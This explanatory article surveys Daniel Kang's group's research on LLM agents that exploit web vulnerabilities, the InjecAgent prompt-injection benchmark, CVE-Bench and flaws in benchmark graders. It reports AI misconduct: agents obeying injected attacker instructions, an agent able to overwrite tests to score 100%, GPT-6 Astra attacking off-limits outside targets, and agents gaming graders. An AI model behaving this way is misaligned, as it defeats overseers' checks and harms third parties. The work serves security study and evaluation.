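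The figures differ between versions. The June 2024 version of *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* stated that there were 15 flaws but listed 14, and gave the five-attempt success rate as 53%. It gave the single-attempt rate as 33.3% in one place and 18% in another. The published version is the one to cite, but its sample is small. Zhu and colleagues also tested o3, a later OpenAI model trained to reason at length, which scored 36%, lower than GPT-4. They attribute this to o3 copying commands from its reference documents without adapting them, which happened in 30% of attempts. But 36% of 14 is five flaws, one fewer than GPT-4.

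*AutoPentest* (2025), a paper on another multi-agent system for testing security, questions the term "zero-day", which usually means a flaw that is not publicly known. Every flaw in the test set had a CVE entry, so the flaws were zero-days only in the sense that the agents did not know about them. This is a reasonable test of discovery, but it is easier than finding something new, because a person had already found each flaw and the team had reproduced it. The agents failed on flaws in parts of a site that no visible page led to, such as an address that the software's public documentation did not mention.

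| | Websites, February 2024 | One-day flaws, April 2024 | Agent teams, 2026 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws | 15 | 15 | 14 |
| Agent had a description | No | Yes | No |
| GPT-4, five attempts | 73.3% | 86.7% | 42% |
| GPT-4, single attempt | 42.7% | 40.0% | 18% |
| Cost per success | $9.81 | $8.80 | $24.40 |
| Estimated cost of a person | $80 | $25 | $75 |

The scores come from tests on different flaws, so they do not form a trend. The human costs differ only because the researchers allowed 100, 30 and 90 minutes of work, all at $50 an hour.

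Fang and Kang also worked with Dylan Bowman to test agents that speak. *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams*, posted in October 2024, reported that agents built on GPT-4o completed the steps of common telephone scams in 36% of attempts, at an average cost of about $0.75 per success. The researchers played the victims themselves, so the result doesn't measure how many real people would have believed the caller.

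### Withheld prompts and advice to companies

Kang and his co-authors did not publish their prompts or code for any of the three hacking studies. In February they argued that security researchers commonly describe a method without the details needed to repeat it, to give others time to put defences in place. They offered the details to researchers on request. They showed each set of findings to OpenAI before publication, and by April OpenAI had asked them not to release the prompts.

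Rohlf found this unconvincing. The attacks were not new, and he thought it safe to assume criminals already had similar tools, so secrecy mostly hurt defenders and anyone who wanted to check the results. Yang also called for the team to share its code. The February experiment partly supports both sides. The documents and instructions the team withheld raised the score from 13% to 73%, so they would have had some value to an unskilled attacker. For the same reason, nobody outside the team could judge the headline result without them. The third study answered one of Rohlf's objections by preventing the agents from searching. The prompts and code stayed private in the 2026 version, again at OpenAI's request.

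Kang opposed secrecy about the flaws themselves. He told The Register that "security through obscurity" was not tenable and that he hoped the work would encourage people to install security patches promptly. This is compatible with withholding prompts, since defenders need a description of a flaw to fix it, not a working attack agent. In Dark Reading's *GPT-4 Can Exploit Most Vulns Just by Reading Threat Advisories*, from the same month, Kang said that GPT-4 "doesn't unlock new capabilities an expert human couldn't do", and he again recommended ordinary good security practice. He worried about non-experts and about later models, which he expected to be far more capable than the tools then available to unskilled hackers.

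He suggested to Adams that AI companies take a "two-tiered approach", giving the public a model that could not do the dangerous tasks and approved developers a less restricted one. The February team had found that OpenAI's service did nothing to block the hacking, which left room for such a change. But the approach works only while the models anyone can download lag behind. Those models scored zero in 2024, though Fang and colleagues already expected further tuning to make them capable of hacking.

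By then Kang had spoken to policymakers and congressional staff, and he said the US National Institute of Standards and Technology was also thinking about the problem. An OpenAI spokesperson thanked the researchers and said the company was always working to make its systems more robust against such abuse.

The 2024 scores are now out of date. *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, a 2026 essay, describes how a team at Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to find about 500 vulnerabilities. The developer Simon Willison (2026) attributed such results to stored knowledge, pattern matching and brute force. Rohlf had dismissed much the same mixture as automation.

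## Testing the tests, and the present research group, 2024 to 2026

The 2024 hacking studies each covered 14 or 15 flaws, and outsiders could not rerun them because the team withheld its prompts and code. A benchmark can be made public without releasing an attack agent, since it needs only the targets and a grader. Kang's group built one benchmark for attacks on agents and another for attacks that agents carry out. By 2025 it was also checking whether people were interpreting scores on such benchmarks correctly.

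### Attacks on agents

*InjecAgent* (2024) measures how often indirect prompt injection works on agents that read text from strangers, such as emails or product reviews. Zhan, Kang and two co-authors wrote 17 ordinary user requests that lead an agent to outside content, and 62 attacker instructions to plant in that content. Pairing each request with each instruction gives 1,054 test cases. In 30 of the instructions, the attacker tells the agent to take a directly harmful action, and in the other 32, to collect private data and send it away.

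The team tested 30 agents. One that used GPT-4 with ReAct, a common method in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting, followed the attacker's instruction in 24% of cases. That rate nearly doubled when the team reinforced the instruction with a fixed, generic prompt. Every case contains an attack, so the 24% does not measure how often agents go wrong in everyday use. It may also understate the danger from a determined attacker, who can revise an instruction that fails.

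### Attacks by agents

*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) reproduced 40 security flaws in free, open-source web applications. All had CVE entries from a six-week period in May and June 2024 and severity scores of at least 9 out of 10. Twelve were in content-management software such as WordPress, and seven were in AI or machine-learning tools.

Each task runs the vulnerable application in a sandbox, usually with its database in a separate container. The team also wrote a working attack for every flaw, to prove that the task was possible. Setting up one flaw took 5 to 24 hours of work. The agent can succeed by achieving any of eight goals:

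- making the site stop responding
- reading files on the server
- creating a file there
- reading a protected database table
- changing the database
- logging in as the administrator
- raising an ordinary user's privileges
- making the server contact a forbidden address

The earlier studies checked for only one kind of attack per flaw. In CVE-Bench, a grader inside the application's container checks for all goals that apply, for instance by testing whether the site still loads or whether a table has changed. The agent gets either no information about the flaw (the zero-day setting) or the public description (the one-day setting).

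An agent from Cybench, an earlier benchmark of hacking-competition puzzles, solved one of the 40 tasks when given the description and five attempts. The group's own team-of-agents design solved about five once it had tools such as sqlmap, one of the scanners Rohlf had named in his first critique. These much lower scores add to the doubts about the 87% that GPT-4 had scored on one-day flaws in 2024.

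| Agent | Version of CVE-Bench | Description given | Attempts | Solved | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench agent | Original, 2025 | Yes | 5 | 2.5% | Zhu and colleagues |
| Team of agents | Original, 2025 | Yes | 5 | 13% | Zhu and colleagues |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 1.0, 34 tasks | No | 1 | 87% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 1.0, 34 tasks | No | 1 | 90% | OpenAI |

The last two scores come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), which reports the company's safety tests of that model. OpenAI left out six tasks because of technical problems running them and ran each of the other 34 three times, so the gap between 87% and 90% is about three runs out of 102.

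Those three runs may have affected a safety classification at OpenAI, which uses CVE-Bench as one of three tests for deciding whether a model might have "High" cybersecurity capability, a rating that brings extra safeguards. CVE-Bench is its measure of consistency. OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.2-Codex had fallen short of the consistency required, while GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three tests. If that judgement rested on CVE-Bench, the classification depended on a difference well within chance. OpenAI called the benchmark a limited measure of risk because it covers only web applications, and said its own experts found the flaws relatively straightforward.

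CVE-Bench now does little to distinguish the strongest models from one another. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) describes the GPT-5.6 models as only slightly better on it than their predecessors. In September OpenAI reported that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, had found previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and built a working attack on the browser's official release, which is much harder than anything in CVE-Bench. Kang states that governments also use CVE-Bench, but the UK AI Security Institute results in the GPT-5.6 card come from other tests.

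CVE-Bench is still hard for models that anyone can download. In *CyberEvolver*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested four models from Chinese developers on version 2.1 without a description. With a simple agent, the models solved 13% to 18% of tasks in one attempt. With the Kang group's team design, the best model, Kimi-K2.5, solved 35% within four attempts. Open models had scored zero in 2024, so the lag that Kang's two-tiered approach depends on has begun to shrink for this kind of task.

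### Two ways for a score to be wrong

At Stanford, Kang had studied what happens when the oracle is wrong. A benchmark's grader is also an oracle, and Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) argued in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that many graders for AI agents are unreliable. The co-authors included Zaharia, Stoica, Steinhardt and staff of the UK institute.

Let C mean that the agent has the skill the benchmark is supposed to test, T that it has done the task, and P that the grader gives it a pass. A sound benchmark needs both

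C ⇔ T and T ⇔ P

The first condition, task validity, fails if an agent can do the task without the skill being tested, or if the task is impossible even with it. The second, outcome validity, fails if the grader passes wrong answers or rejects right ones.

τ-bench (or TAU-bench), in which agents handle requests from customers of an airline or a shop, fails the first condition. In 38% of the airline tasks the customer wants something the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse. The grader counts such a task as done if the database is unchanged at the end. An agent that returned only empty replies therefore passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35%. A better grader could also have caught this, by checking that the agent had told the customer no, so the two conditions overlap in practice.

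WebArena, which tests agents on websites, shows a failure of the second kind. One task asked how long a route would take. The correct answer was 63 minutes, but WebArena accepted an agent's answer of "45 + 8 minutes", which adds up to 53. WebArena grades some answers by matching text and others by asking a language model to judge them. Text matching would not have found 63 in that answer, so the language model presumably made the mistake. Zhu and colleagues criticised WebArena for using a language model as a judge without first measuring its accuracy. They estimated that WebArena's grading problems inflated scores by 1.4 to 5.2 percentage points.

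Coding benchmarks have a similar weakness. SWE-bench gives an agent a reported problem from a real software project and runs tests on the agent's patch. A wrong patch passes if no test covers the case it gets wrong. *UTBoost* (2025), which Kang and Yuxuan Zhu wrote with Boxi Yu and Pinjia He, used a language model to write additional tests and found 345 wrong patches that SWE-bench had marked as passes. Correcting these results affected 40.9% of the leaderboard entries for SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of tasks, and 24.4% of those for SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI and the SWE-bench team had engaged 93 engineers to check the 500 tasks in Verified by hand, but 26 of the tasks still had too few tests.

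False passes do most damage on hard benchmarks. Suppose an agent truly solves a share p of the tasks and the grader passes a share f of its failures. Its score is then

q = p + (1 − p)·f

If a benchmark wrongly passes 5% of the tasks an agent fails to solve (f = 5%), an agent that solves 80% of the tasks scores 81%, while one that solves 5% scores 9.75%, nearly double its real success rate. Agents usually score in that low range on new benchmarks for dangerous skills.

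### The checklist, and its use on CVE-Bench

Zhu and colleagues turned these lessons into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. Under its guidelines for task validity, developers should use fixed versions of all tools, clear leftovers between tasks, keep the answers out of the agent's reach and provide an automatic solver that proves each task possible. The checks for outcome validity depend on the type of answer. For example, a text matcher must not reward an agent for listing every possible answer, and a developer who uses a language model as a judge must measure how often it agrees with people. For the third part, reporting, developers should publish their data and grader, estimate the effect of flaws they cannot remove, and give baselines and statistical uncertainty. If checking every label is impractical, they can check a sample and calculate a bound on the error, much as Kang had done for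 video queries.

The team applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity, seven with outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in reporting. In SWE-Lancer, an agent could overwrite the tests and score 100% without doing any of the work. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 points because its random tests never varied the shape of the data. OSWorld scored agents too low because websites had changed since its release and broken 13 of the 46 tasks in its browser section, which lowered one leading agent's score by 28 points. The team chose the ten benchmarks from tests that leading AI companies use or that had won awards, so they are not a random sample, but their errors affect published comparisons.

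OSWorld's developers released a repaired version, OSWorld-Verified, in July 2025, the month the checklist came out, though the repairs were probably already under way. OpenAI has since found the same two kinds of fault in tests it uses. It replaced a set of research questions after finding that some were unsolvable under test conditions. It also tightened the grading of SEC-bench Pro, a security benchmark, and sent the improvement to the benchmark's maintainer.

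Kang's group also found faults in CVE-Bench. One grader checked for attacks that infer a database's contents from its response times. It passed the agent if a delay command appeared in the database's log, even if the command had never run. This inflated scores by 32.5 points. A second grader checked whether the website's server had contacted a forbidden address, but the agent could pass by contacting that address directly. Fixing this lowered success rates by 10 points.

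A score of 13% cannot include an error of 32.5 points, so the comparison must have used different agents or a different build from the original results. The later scores are more likely to be affected. OpenAI was still using version 1.0 of CVE-Bench in July 2026, although Fan and colleagues had used version 2.1 by May. If version 1.0 contains the faulty graders and OpenAI did not repair them itself, some of the passes in its 90% score may be false.

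Fixing individual graders may not be enough for a test of hacking. In *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent skilled at finding weaknesses may exploit those in the benchmark instead of attacking the target. They distinguish inner protections, which rely on the agent's good behaviour, from outer ones, such as strict isolation of the answers. CVE-Bench uses an inner protection, an instruction not to attack the grader, and runs the grader in the same container as the application under attack. Such instructions help but are not reliable. The UK AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs of simulated security challenges that did not specify whether the internet was off limits. After the institute ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra still attacked outside targets in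 2 of 500 runs.

Abdelnabi and colleagues also warn that a fixed set of flaws becomes a less reliable test as patches and explanations enter models' training data. CVE-Bench's flaws have been public since mid-2024, so a 2026 model may have memorized some of them. OpenAI saw this on another benchmark, ExploitBench, where Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and then successfully exploited a different one it had memorized. In response, OpenAI built a version from flaws disclosed after the model's training cutoff. Kang's group had used the same safeguard in its 2024 study of agent teams, but it protects a benchmark only until the next generation of models.

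### The group in late 2026

In October 2026, *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu et al., 2026) reported that hidden behaviours in a model can survive later training. Its first author, Qiusi Zhan, had worked on the 2023 study of GPT-4's safety training and was still at Illinois, as was the second author, Nian Lyu. The paper lists a second affiliation for Kang, Measuring AI Progress, Inc., which he shares with co-author Chris Canal. Other co-authors came from the UK AI Security Institute and MATS, which pairs trainees in AI safety research with mentors.

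Yuxuan Zhu led CVE-Bench, the checklist and the 2026 version of the agent-team study. Tengjun Jin, second author of the checklist, came from the database side of the group. Jin's master's thesis under Kang, *Accelerating queries for structured and unstructured data* (2024), describes a layer Jin built on top of an ordinary database to answer queries from samples, within an error limit the user sets. It was up to 87 times faster than running the full query. A second system, AIDB, let users query the output of machine-learning models as if it were an ordinary table, and cut calls to those models by up to 98%. Jin, Zhu and Antony Kellermann, the second author of CVE-Bench, were all at Illinois when the checklist appeared in 2025. Richard Fang and Akul Gupta, who worked on the 2024 hacking studies, listed Illinois as their affiliation on the CVE-Bench paper.

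Kang's profile on the Illinois computer science department's website lists him as an assistant professor, but it still includes a call for doctoral applicants for autumn 2023. Schmidt Sciences lists the same rank, along with a courtesy appointment in electrical and computer engineering. Its Science of Trustworthy AI programme is funding him to develop two more sets of benchmarks for agents that break into web systems. Open Philanthropy helped fund both InjecAgent and the checklist.

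Some of the group's recent work tries to make agents safer. In *SafeSearch*, Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025) studied agents that search for information before they answer. Zhan did the work during an internship at Amazon. When used as a search agent, a model that would otherwise refuse a harmful question may look up related material and summarise it. Search agents gave harmful answers up to twice as often as the same models without search, and up to three times as often after training that rewarded only correct answers.

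SafeSearch mixes ordinary questions with harmful ones during training. It rewards correct answers to the ordinary questions. For harmful questions, it penalises unsafe answers and scores safe ones from 1 to 4 for helpfulness, so a flat refusal does not earn the highest score. It also rewards or penalises each search query, because an agent that searches for dangerous material is more likely to repeat it. The first version of the paper reported a fall in harmful output of over 70%. A later version reported a fall of over 90% for a model with 7 billion weights, which answered ordinary questions about as accurately as a model trained for accuracy alone. A language model judged which answers were harmful. The checklist requires developers to validate this kind of grader, and Zhan and colleagues did test its reliability.

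### Hacking deployed systems to change what companies do

Kang also mentors at MATS, giving each trainee half an hour a week. On his page there, *Daniel Kang*, he offers two lines of work. One is verification, using zero-knowledge proofs or trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor that can attest to the code they ran. The other is hacking AI systems already in use to show that they are insecure. Kang writes that the goal is to "force companies to invest in alignment techniques" that could solve the underlying problems.

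The trouble with this plan is that a company can respond to an embarrassing demonstration without fixing the underlying problem. It can block the specific attack, train its next model on the test's format (which Abdelnabi and colleagues call benchmaxxing), or put barriers around the model. OpenAI added filters and monitoring when it classed its models as High in cybersecurity, partly based on CVE-Bench, and it now limits access to the most sensitive abilities to approved defenders. These measures are close to the two-tiered access Kang recommended in 2024 and may well reduce harm, but most of them would work the same way around a badly aligned model.

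For some attacks, barriers may even be the better investment, since an agent that cannot send money cannot be tricked into sending it. Kang's best answer is that useful agents need the permissions attackers want to exploit. An email assistant must be able to read and send messages, and limiting its permissions does not help it distinguish its user's instructions from those in a stranger's message. The model has to make that distinction, and GPT-4 failed to in about a quarter of InjecAgent's cases. Kang's case for investing in the models themselves is therefore strongest for prompt injection and weaker for hacking by malicious users, because a company can restrict who gets access.
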